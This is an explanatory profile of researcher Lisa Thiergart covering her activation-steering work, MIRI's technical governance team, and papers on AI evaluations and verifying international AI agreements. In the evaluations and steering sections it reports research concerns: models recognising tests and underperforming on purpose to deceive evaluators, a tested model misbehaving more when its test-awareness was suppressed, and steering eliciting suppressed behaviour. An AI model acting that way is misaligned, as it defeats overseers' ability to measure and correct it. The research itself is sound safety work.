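# Lisa Thiergart's career in AI safety: activation steering, MIRI's technical governance team and AI security

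## Who is Lisa Thiergart, and how did she come to AI safety?

Lisa Thiergart is a computer scientist who works on protecting the most advanced AI systems from attack by states. She founded and runs Security Level 5, which MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls an "AI Security Tech Lab". The name comes from the highest of five AI security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Security at that level should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

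She came to that work through AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Modern AI systems learn from data instead of having their aims written in code, so they can pick up aims that their makers did not want. In the neighbouring field of interpretability, researchers examine the numbers that a neural network computes and try to work out what they stand for. MATS (formerly SERI MATS) pairs newcomers to such research with experienced mentors, who each lead a research stream with its own agenda and methods. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI.

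In 2022, Thiergart took part in Entrepreneur First, a programme for people who want to found companies. In January 2023 she helped organise a workshop on neurotechnology and alignment. The same year she was a MATS scholar under the researcher Alex Turner and worked with him on activation steering, a way of shifting a language model's output by adding numbers to its internal computations. According to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart*, she joined the institute as research manager in summer 2023 and founded its technical governance team in February 2024. By spring 2025 she had moved to security. In her 30 May talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she named Phil Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), as her co-lead on the SL5 Task Force. She was a senior director at IST before she founded Security Level 5.

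### Training and fellowships

Most public information about Thiergart's education comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations she has worked with, and people usually supply such biographies themselves. Two of them, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart* and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart*, match almost word for word, so together they count as only one source. They give almost no dates.

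MIRI's biography gives the fullest account of Thiergart's education. She has a BSc in computer science from the Technical University of Munich. MIRI also lists an honours degree in technology management and entrepreneurship, but doesn't name the institution. She did graduate studies at the Georgia Institute of Technology in machine learning and in reinforcement learning for robotics, where a machine learns by trial and error from a reward. None of the biographies lists a degree from Georgia Tech, and MATS describes her time there as graduate research. She also took some coursework in medicine and neuroscience.

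She was a Fulbright scholar and took part in 5050, a programme for founders by the investment firm Fifty Years, according to MATS, which gives no year for either. She also worked for several academic labs and start-ups, which her Oxford biography does not name. Entrepreneur First is the only dated entry from before her safety work.

Her later fellowships came from the Foresight Institute in 2024, a programme named Brains in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2026. She has also advised Foresight on AI safety grants and mentored for MATS. Accounts of her standing at Oxford differ. Foresight Institute's 2026 page *Lisa Thiergart* describes her as a student for the DPhil, Oxford's doctorate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists her as a "DPhil Affiliate", and MATS also mentions an affiliation. "DPhil Affiliate" is the safer description because it comes from the university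 itself.

None of these texts gives her reasons for moving into AI safety. The closest is a first-person note that she evidently wrote in 2023, on an older Foresight Institute page also titled *Lisa Thiergart*. In it, she described herself as a computer scientist turned technical safety researcher and listed neurotechnology and entrepreneurship as her other interests. Her public involvement in neurotechnology came before her public involvement in AI safety.

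### The neurotechnology workshop

Thiergart's first public work on alignment was a two-hour workshop in January 2023. It followed a November 2022 gathering in Paris of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has promoted ambitious technologies since 1987. Thiergart and Sumner Norman wrote up the discussion in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023), which Thiergart posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 May 2023. Norman was a Caltech researcher who worked on brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it.

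Sixteen technical researchers and specialists took part. David Dalrymple, a researcher at Oxford, opened with a talk that set the working definitions. The participants then collected every idea they could think of for using neurotechnology in alignment, with a preference for ideas that might work soon, and sorted them into six groups:

- brain–computer interfaces that extract human knowledge, for instance by recording brain activity on a very large scale and inferring from it a map of human values
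- neurotechnology that enhances people, so that alignment researchers think better or share ideas directly from brain to brain
- research into how people form values, with the aim of training AI systems to form theirs in a similar way
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human thinking with the output of AI systems
- whole brain emulation, which reproduces the structure and function of a brain in software
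- brain–computer interfaces that supply a reward signal, so that people's reactions to an action an AI system is considering help to train the system

The write-up's ideas under the first of these include inserting the inferred values into a model through activation engineering, the family of methods Thiergart worked on at MATS that year.

Next, the participants ranked the groups on four criteria: time, cost, feasibility and impact on alignment. Each criterion had its own breakout room, and people chose which one to join. The definitions used assumptions to keep the criteria separate. For time, participants asked how long the devices and methods would take if neuroscience went very well. For feasibility, they assumed that good enough devices and AI methods already existed, and asked how likely the approach was to work. For impact, they assumed the approach would succeed and ignored deadlines.

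The main finding was that the approaches participants thought would help alignment most were also the ones they judged slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception, because they rated it slow and hard without expecting a matching benefit. Timing mattered because a technology meant to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) safe would come too late if AGI arrived first. Participants didn't agree on when AGI would arrive, but they agreed that the longer a technology took to develop, the less it was likely to contribute.

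This is thin evidence, as the organisers largely acknowledged. Nobody chose the room for cost, so they "quickly ranked" the groups on cost themselves and asked readers to treat the result with caution. The other three rankings are also weak, because each came from a room of about five people who ordered six broad categories in part of a two-hour meeting. A trend across six such points reflects the intuitions of a few well-informed people. The definitions make the results harder to interpret. Participants ranked feasibility on the assumption that the hardware exists, yet the write-up treats slow hardware development as a major risk for the whole field. Its closing advice also recommends "neuro & interpretability" as an affordable group, though none of the six groups has that name.

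One LessWrong commenter questioned the hardware, guessing that most of the interesting ideas would need millions of precise connections to the brain, which large electrodes could not safely provide. One of the organisers agreed, saying that devices that might plausibly be in people within five years had hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best. Electrodes also kill cells. The "butcher number", the count of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded, was about 200 for the Utah array, an established implant, and about 2.5 for a finer probe. Recording a whole brain would need a butcher number of zero. The write-up described light and ultrasound as more promising, since they do less damage, although tissue scatters light and ultrasound lacks fine resolution.

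In the same reply, the organiser underestimated how long it would take to record every neuron in a brain. The organiser cited an estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. Starting from 10,000 neurons, the organiser put a complete recording of a mouse brain (about 100 million neurons) in 2030 and of a human brain (about 100 billion) in 2104. At that rate, the mouse brain would actually take some 13 doublings, or about 98 years, and the human brain about 172 years. This moves the dates to the 2120s and near the end of the next century, which strengthens the workshop's pessimism about time.

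Another commenter thought the participants had undersold cyborgism. The commenter argued that tools that speed up alignment research can also sell commercially, and that their makers can measure progress by asking researchers whether the tools help. On this view, cyborgism can speed up all the other research, and much of cyborgism needs no implant. The disagreement is partly about the definition, because the workshop deliberately used the term more broadly than the LessWrong writers who wanted language models to assist human thought.

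The write-up compares funding one large bet with funding many small ones. Concentrating money on whole brain emulation might bring it forward, and its medical and commercial uses could attract outside investors. But participants considered it among the most uncertain approaches, and if the bet failed, the alternatives would be far behind. The write-up therefore favours exploring several approaches while so little is known, and studying costs and technical obstacles more closely before moving much money away from other alignment research. It adds that a technology should possibly not count as alignment work if it improves AI capabilities more than AI safety.

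According to its opening disclaimer, the post is preliminary and "does not necessarily represent any single participant's or author's viewpoint", so it can't be taken as Thiergart's own programme. A talk she gave that same week is the better source for her opinions in 2023.

### The Foresight talk and her timelines

Thiergart and Norman had released the write-up to feed discussion at a second meeting, which began the day it went online. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on that meeting, which was held near Oxford on 22 and 23 May with about thirty invited researchers. The organisers started from the idea that software copied from a human brain might share human values simply because it came from one. If such software arrived before other forms of AGI, or alongside them, it might lower the risk. They said this would work only if AGI was not too close,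 a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and rushing did not create new dangers or ethical problems.

In May 2023, Thiergart, whose affiliation Foresight listed as SERI MATS, gave a talk called "Alignment Perspectives". According to the published summary, she pointed to the rapid advance of large language models and worried that the leading AI companies' alignment strategies lacked adequate safeguards. She had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. The summary describes her reasons only as technical considerations and alignment concerns.

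The five-year figure comes from the report and from the page for the recording, Thiergart's *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, which has nearly the same summary. Both paraphrase her, and neither includes her definition of "dangerous" or how probable she thought it was that such AI would arrive within five years. The figure could be her median guess or a date by which she thought people ought to be ready.

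Her five-year estimate was on the short side for the meeting, but not extreme. Dalrymple's talk there planned for ten years. In an informal survey, participants gave widely varying dates for AGI, though Foresight Institute noted that they tended to think short timelines plausible. Opinions on emulation varied even more. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought every synapse could be scanned in one year for under $100 million. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that an age of brain emulations could begin in the next century. If Thiergart's estimate was right, emulation could help only if it arrived on something close to McIntyre's schedule.

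She thought emulation might be useful for alignment, but warned that regulation and moral objections could slow it down. She also counted emulation, along with narrow forms of AI, among the possible threats. She feared that widely available information about advanced technology could lead to the downfall of society, and she wanted people to look for more cautious and confidential ways of sharing it. The January write-up also discusses secrecy, regulation and the choice between neurotechnology and other alignment research, and the talk is some evidence that she held those concerns herself.

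At the end, the participants formed project groups and voted on them. A proposal to map how brain–computer interfaces could serve AI safety came third and won $1,000. Its reasoning resembles that of the January write-up, which was to try many approaches in parallel while little is known and then narrow down. Foresight's report does not list the group's members, and the resemblance is not enough to credit Thiergart with the project.

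After joining MIRI that summer, she wrote in her note for Foresight Institute that she was still part of its neurotechnology group and very interested in whole brain emulation and human enhancement. Her later MIRI biography puts AI security and ways of checking compliance with international agreements first, and describes emulation as a "(side) interest".

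## What did she contribute to activation steering in Team Shard?

Thiergart was in the third MATS cohort and, according to MIRI, spent eight months on alignment research in the programme. Turner's group there calls itself Team Shard, after shard theory. The theory holds that a trained AI system has many values, or "shards", rather than a single overriding goal, and that its situation determines which are active. If so, the system's current goal should show up in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Changing those numbers could then change the goal without retraining the system.

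Five people did the team's first work on language models. Turner led the project and came up with activation addition (ActAdd), the team's steering method. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and produced the quantitative results. David Udell wrote much of the first write-up, a May 2023 post, and Ulisse Mini ran the computing infrastructure and tried the method on another model. The post lists Thiergart as a researcher. Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol then wrote most of the paper based on the post, and Juan Vazquez later added experiments to it.

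Thiergart contributed a testimonial to the page on which Turner and Alex Cloud recruit new scholars. Cloud is a former scholar who now mentors the group with Turner. She wrote that Team Shard "helped me break into the AI safety world" and that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously and develop them. Testimonials on a recruitment page are bound to be favourable, but the remark about her ideas fits her work there, since her main experiment began with one of them.

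The method came out of work on a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. The team recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it as the network ran, the network mostly ignored the cheese. Another vector drew the network towards the top-right corner, and both vectors worked when applied together. Thiergart wrote up part of this work with Turner and Peli Grietzer. Turner, Mini and colleagues later thanked her in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) for helping with funding and setting up the project. They named her as an author of that announcement, but she is not an author of the maze paper.

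### How activation addition works

The team did most of its language-model experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 48 layers uses the streams and adds to them. The model then computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state of the last token's stream.

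Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, which sets the strength. The result is the steering vector.
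5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the steering vector to the activations before the same layer, and let the model carry on.

The model continues from h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h stands for the activations for the new prompt, h₊ and h₋ for the recorded activations, and c for the coefficient. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

The post explains the addition with a toy example in which each stream holds one number instead of 1,600. The prompt "I love dogs" has four tokens, because the software puts a marker in front of the three words. Just before layer 6, the four streams hold −10, 20, 35 and 5. The prompt "wedding" has two tokens, the marker and the word, whose streams hold −10 and 36. Adding these with a coefficient of 1 changes the first two streams of "I love dogs" to −20 and 56, while "love" and "dogs" stay at 35 and 5. The remaining layers work from these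 altered numbers, so the model's predictions change. A coefficient of 2 would add −20 and 72 instead.

The example leaves out the second prompt. In practice, both prompts start with the same marker, which has the same activations in each, so the subtraction cancels them and the first number of the vector is zero. Adding "Love" alone didn't produce loving text, but adding "Love" minus "Hate", with a coefficient of 5, turned the opening "I hate you because" into a compliment.

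It is odd that this works, because GPT-2-XL never had to handle such sums in training. The team's explanation is that the model represents many features of text as directions in its activation space, and that a direction such as the one from hate to love stays roughly the same whatever the text is about. Adding a vector along that direction therefore pushes the output the same way in many contexts. In a control experiment that gave this some support, random vectors of the same size as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had little visible effect on the text, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. Thiergart worked on the theory of how and why steering works, though the team didn't say which of the explanations were hers.

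### Her experiment on position

A steering vector usually covers fewer tokens than the prompt, so somebody has to decide which tokens receive it. The team had been adding it at the front. Thiergart had the idea of varying the position, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote that section of the post. In the toy example, the three choices give these values before layer 6:

| Position of the vector | Marker | I | love | dogs |
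|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Front | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Middle | −10 | 10 | 71 | 5 |
| End | −10 | 20 | 25 | 41 |

For the main test, Thiergart used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and the vector "wedding" minus a space, added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 1. She generated 100 completions for each position of the vector and counted occurrences of nine wedding-related words, including "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". Completions averaged 0.70 wedding words with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. They stayed coherent with the vector at the front or in the middle, but with it at the end, the grammar or syntax often broke down where the new text began.

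The team concluded that adding the vector to later streams steers the model more strongly, but that changing the last stream, which produces the first new word, leaves the model no time to recover. When the vector is added to an earlier stream, the last stream receives the wedding theme only through the layers that pass information between tokens.

The next-word probabilities, this time with a coefficient of 4, show what went wrong. After "said", the unsteered model predicted punctuation such as a quotation mark or a colon. With the vector added at the end, its five most likely next words were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". One reader of the post noticed that these words fit well after "wedding", so the model behaved much as if "wedding" had replaced "said".

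The breakdown at the end position is a more solid finding than the rise from 0.70 to 0.87, which is weak evidence. The post gives no error margins, but if the word counts varied as independent rare events do, a gap of 0.17 between two averages of 100 completions would be about 1.4 standard errors. Two identical settings would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in six. Wedding words tend to cluster, which makes chance differences larger. Text that repeats the topic without making sense can also score high on a word count, and the end position produced the most broken text.

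Other choices changed the count by much more than the 0.17 difference from position. For the paper, the team later ran the same prompt at the same layer and coefficient, again with the vector at the front but made from the plural "weddings", and the completions averaged nearly 1.8 wedding words. The two runs may also have differed in other ways, such as the length of the completions.

In her section, Thiergart called for tests on other prompts and with more completions. The later version of the paper has a fuller list of experiments, but it includes no such tests. Turner and colleagues still wrote in that version that later positions give stronger steering and that changing the last stream "reliably causes broken syntax", which a test on one prompt can't establish. They kept the vector at the front in all their own experiments and listed position among the settings that make ActAdd harder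 to use than a prompt.

### What the team found

In the post's main test, the team checked whether steering could promote a topic without making the model worse on other topics. They had GPT-4 write one essay on the wedding industry and one on shipping, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without steering. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity below 1 means steering improved the prediction. For comparison, the team also put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence as ordinary text.

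| Perplexity ratio | Steering | Adding the word |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Both methods helped on weddings by about the same amount. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13 per cent, while steering made almost no difference. This is good evidence that steering differs from adding a word to the prompt. It doesn't show that steering beats prompting, because nobody who wanted a model to discuss weddings would just type "weddings" first, as the team pointed out.

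The clean result also depended on the layer where the team added the vector, which was before layer 16 in this comparison. Adding it before layer 9 or earlier made the model noticeably worse at the shipping sentences. Thiergart's position experiment used layer 6, where the topic effect is strong but side effects are more likely.

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. They also couldn't give the model a conditional instruction, such as to shout whenever it mentioned a goose. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined the text, while an anger vector with a coefficient of 2,000 left it readable, and they didn't know why. Most of the striking samples in the post were the best of three.

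The team ran larger tests for the paper, which came out later in 2023. On 300,000 web documents, the wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions more as wedding words became more frequent. The team also generated 200 completions while steering at each layer. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent contained a wedding word, against about 2 per cent without steering. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank general-knowledge questions. These results are stronger than the post's, but they still come mostly from one topic and one old model. On Llama-13B, a larger model from Meta, the team's vectors for anger, for avoiding talk of injury and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome failed.

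The 2024 revision added Vazquez's tests on newer models and comparisons with other ways of controlling text. It also had a new title, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, which refers to the whole family of methods instead of the team's own method. By then, Thiergart's affiliation had changed from SERI MATS to MIRI.

Turner and colleagues called the revision's results on toxicity and sentiment state of the art. The sentiment results only partly support this. When asked to continue a negative film review in a positive way, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B succeeded 42 per cent of the time without steering and 67 per cent with it, the best score in the comparison. But the rival methods ran on an older model, OPT. On OPT, steering reached 56 per cent, while PREADD, a method that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, reached 62. In the other direction, from positive to negative,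 PREADD reached 63 per cent and steering 43. Steering harmed fluency far less than PREADD did, but it still made the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt than no steering at all.

The revision's comparison of steering with prompting also uses a weak baseline. Prompted OPT turned negative reviews positive only 37 per cent of the time, less than the 45 per cent the team measured with no prompt or steering. OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was a poor test of what a good prompt could do.

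The team hoped that steering could help with alignment. They speculated that it alters a model's current mix of goals, and that a later method might make a model more helpful or honest by adding a suitable vector. They also saw that steering could be misused, since a vector might bring out behaviour that safety training had only made unlikely. Their tests on weddings and film reviews provide little evidence about either possibility.

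### Did she help to pioneer steering?

Thiergart's biographies describe her part in increasingly strong terms. In her own 2023 note for the Foresight Institute, she wrote only that she had "worked on activation engineering" with Turner. Her MATS biography says she helped pioneer activation steering, and MIRI credits her and Turner with pioneering it. Her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative biography says she "pioneered the technique of Activation Steering with Alex Turner". Turner and Cloud list "pioneering steering vectors" for language models among Team Shard's achievements.

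In the first version of the paper, Turner and colleagues describe activation engineering "as pioneered by" Nishant Subramani and two colleagues in 2022, and by another group in 2023. Subramani's group had added "steering vectors" to the activations of a small GPT-2 model. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, until the model produced a chosen sentence. They could also change the sentiment of a sentence by adding and subtracting such vectors. Similar arithmetic had worked on words in 2013, when researchers found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". By 2016, others were adding smiles to computer-generated faces in much the same way.

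Team Shard added a much simpler way to get a steering vector for a language model. ActAdd needs one pair of prompts and no optimisation, so the team could find a working vector within minutes and then try another. That advance justifies saying that the team helped pioneer steering, but saying it "pioneered the technique" without mentioning earlier work claims too much.

Turner came up with the idea of activation addition. The contributions section of the post credits Thiergart with the work on position and with work on theory. Turner's announcement of the paper later in 2023 listed her role as "Helped manage project", although she was its second author. The 2024 revision lists the position idea, the experiment and the theory again, and doesn't mention management.

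These credits are compatible if the announcement covered only the work of turning the post into a paper, while the revision covered the whole project. They don't explain why she is listed second, ahead of Leech, who wrote the main text, and MacDiarmid, who wrote most of the code library. The team gave no rule for the order of names, so her place in it is poor evidence of how much she did. Based on the credits, she is best described as an early member of the team that developed ActAdd who designed and ran one of its smaller experiments.

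### Steering since 2023

Team Shard's next steering method, contrastive activation addition, averaged the differences over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. Thiergart was not among its authors. Unlike the earlier method, contrastive activation addition added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Researchers who tested such averaged vectors in 2024 found that they often failed even on the tasks they were built for.

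*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared steering with the methods it was meant to complement. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models had to work a large set of concepts into their answers. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, and steering did worse than both. Vectors made by subtracting average activations, the closest relatives of ActAdd in the comparison, were much better at detecting a concept in a text than at steering a model towards it. The Gemma models follow instructions well, unlike GPT-2-XL and OPT, so the 2023 comparisons with prompting have little bearing on current systems.

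Steering has proved more useful as a research tool. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed vectors for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up, again by subtracting average activations. They used these vectors to track how a model's character shifted during finetuning. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training also made the model less likely to acquire that trait. The same year, Anthropic used steering in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to that recognition, and the model misbehaved more often under some of these interventions.

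## What did she do at MIRI, and what did its technical governance team argue?

Thiergart joined MIRI to manage alignment research just as its leaders were concluding that such research would probably come too late. MIRI announced her appointment as research manager in October 2023, along with new leadership. Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Nate Soares president and Eliezer Yudkowsky chair of the board. Thiergart's job was to manage the research staff and their projects, develop a new research strategy and build new teams. The three leaders disagreed about which technical directions were most promising, so the board gave each a separate research budget. In her 2023 note for Foresight, Thiergart wrote that she managed "various theoretical and empirical alignment agendas".

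### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research push, but Soares wrote in 2020 that this had "largely failed".

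In January 2024, Bourgon wrote in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. MIRI's policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

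MIRI turned to policy mainly because its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. They had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI's leaders had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds. In its December 2024 funding update, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

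One reader of Bourgon's post thought the pessimism about alignment was premature. The reader counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of whom shared the same assumptions, and so considered their lack of success weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Another reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment appeared to advance. Someone, evidently from MIRI, replied that the strategy did depend on this pessimism, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

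### Her dissent and the new team

Thiergart disagreed with the strategy too, in a signed footnote to Bourgon's post. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers. She wanted them to do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought working out how to regulate using metrics should be a priority for at least one to two years.

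Thiergart also wanted to reach a different audience from MIRI, which planned to address the broad public, often with philosophical arguments. She thought technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were "more critically missing". She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

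This footnote is the closest thing to her own account of why she moved from interpretability to governance, but it is about what MIRI should do. She doesn't seem to have explained her own reasons in any public text.

The next month she founded the technical governance team, which closely matched what she had asked for. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications staff, wrote in the institute's newsletter that the team would study the limits of AI companies' safety policies, look for better safety standards, answer government consultations and advise policymakers. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who had worked on technical alignment at MIRI since December 2022, and aimed to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Aaron Scher joined in July. Thiergart still managed MIRI's whole research programme when the newsletter came out. She later became the team's research lead, and MIRI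 listed concrete proposals for regulation among her work there.

### What evaluations can show

Thiergart wrote two papers with Barnett, who was the first author of both. The papers are about evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had built their plans for avoiding catastrophes around such tests. In *Declare and Justify* (November 2024), Barnett and Thiergart described the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design "proxy" tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Then they try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer withholds the model or deals with the risk before releasing it. If it fails, the developer infers that the model is safe to release.

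That inference depends on assumptions that developers rarely state. Barnett and Thiergart thought some of them might be justifiable when the danger is a person misusing a model, but were much less hopeful about justifying them when the danger is a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable with expert help | Much harder, because the AI may notice routes people miss |
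| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable | No clear way to justify it |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |

Predicting what future models will do requires further assumptions. Evaluators look for "precursor" abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But evaluators have no general method for showing that one ability must come before another, or that the gap between them will be long enough for the next round of tests to detect the first before the second appears.

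Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators who rely on evaluations should make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. They argued that development should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts should be satisfied that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

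This rule might stop frontier development immediately. Barnett and Thiergart thought several of the assumptions were impossible to justify at present, so a regulator who agreed would have to reject any high-risk system whose safety case depended on them. They presented the proposal as a practical aid to transparency and didn't discuss the downsides of such a halt. People who share MIRI's view of the danger may welcome a halt, but for anyone else, flaws in the tests don't justify one without a separate argument about how dangerous the systems are.

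The opposite risk is that developers would treat the list as paperwork. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that filling in a documentation checklist can't establish that the evidence supports a claim. Review by outside experts would partly address this, but Barnett and Thiergart gave those experts no standard for deciding when a justification is good enough. The 2026 paper would have assessors base the evidence they require on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist.

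A month later, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has that ability, but if it fails, someone may later find a better way to use it. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. After a Google project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

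Evaluations could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Evaluators might be better if they had access that attackers lack, such as to a version of the model without safety training. They would lose this advantage if someone stole or leaked the model's weights, so this kind of safety case also depends on security. Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models.

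A fair objection is that no test proves the absence of a fault. Engineers certify aircraft by testing until the remaining doubt is acceptable, and AI evaluators could do the same, using several independent teams and a wide safety margin. The paper's best reply is that a misaligned AI system, unlike an aircraft, might recognise a test and fail it on purpose. Further training can bring out hidden abilities when people have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of hacking methods that humans haven't discovered. The argument is therefore much stronger for models that can deceive their evaluators.

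Barnett and Thiergart had feared that models might recognise when they were being tested. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly support them, since the model often did. But Anthropic also used steering in those tests, which suggests a partial way round this problem. Barnett and Thiergart had limited their claim to methods that measure observed behaviour, whereas steering lets evaluators change what happens inside the model and see whether its good behaviour lasts.

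They wrote that they "do not have an adequate answer" to what should replace evaluations. For the meantime, they recommended giving independent auditors the same access as developers, halting development at conservative red lines, and investing much more in security, research and monitoring for misalignment.

### How countries could check an agreement on AI

MIRI hoped for an international halt, which raised the question of how to tell whether a country was keeping to it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China could check each other. The report is dated November 2024 and came out as a preprint in June 2025. It gives their own views, not MIRI's official position, and much of it surveys mechanisms that other researchers had proposed.

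Scher and Thiergart argued that a country might sign an agreement and secretly break it, because the benefits of more capable AI go mostly to the country that builds it, while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. They assumed that a cheating country might spend billions of dollars on evading inspectors. They also assumed worldwide political will to cooperate, comparable in strength to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

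Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips. Countries would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would visit, check a random sample of serial identifiers and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips. This would need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Existing chips would be hard to find, because there were already millions and nobody had kept a central register. New chips would be easier to find, since fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones.

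Chips could also report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, but if a state extracted the key, another chip could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand such an attack.

The team preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because AI data centres are hard to tell apart from other data centres and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would still need to monitor known data centres, and governments could help by moving AI chips into a few sites, away from military bases.

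Next, inspectors would have to make sure that known chips weren't carrying out a forbidden training run. One approach is to account for how a data centre's chips were used. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days give 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the operator must show that the remaining 360,000 are too few for a violation. The check is weaker if a state can pool the unexplained hours from many data centres.

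Inspectors could confirm what the chips had done by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. They would need access to code and model weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Measuring power use from outside would expose fewer secrets, but a state could disguise training as ordinary use, perhaps by accepting a 20 per cent slowdown.

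Scher and Thiergart thought limiting the connections between chips was more promising. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. A model could still send text to its users, but the groups couldn't exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a big model together. Existing networking equipment, cameras and inspections would probably be enough, and nobody would need to see the code. The limits might also block harmless uses such as generating video, and a training method that needed less communication could get round them. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea for new chips, and Scher and Thiergart worked out how to apply it to existing ones.

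Countries might also want to test each other's models. They would need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. A secure area of the chip could provide this proof by computing a digital fingerprint of the model each time. Even then, the tests would have the limits that Thiergart and Barnett described.

| Purpose | Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Register of owners and locations, with counts on site | Under 1 year |
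| Finding chips | Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Finding chips | Timing chips' replies to distant servers | 2–4 years |
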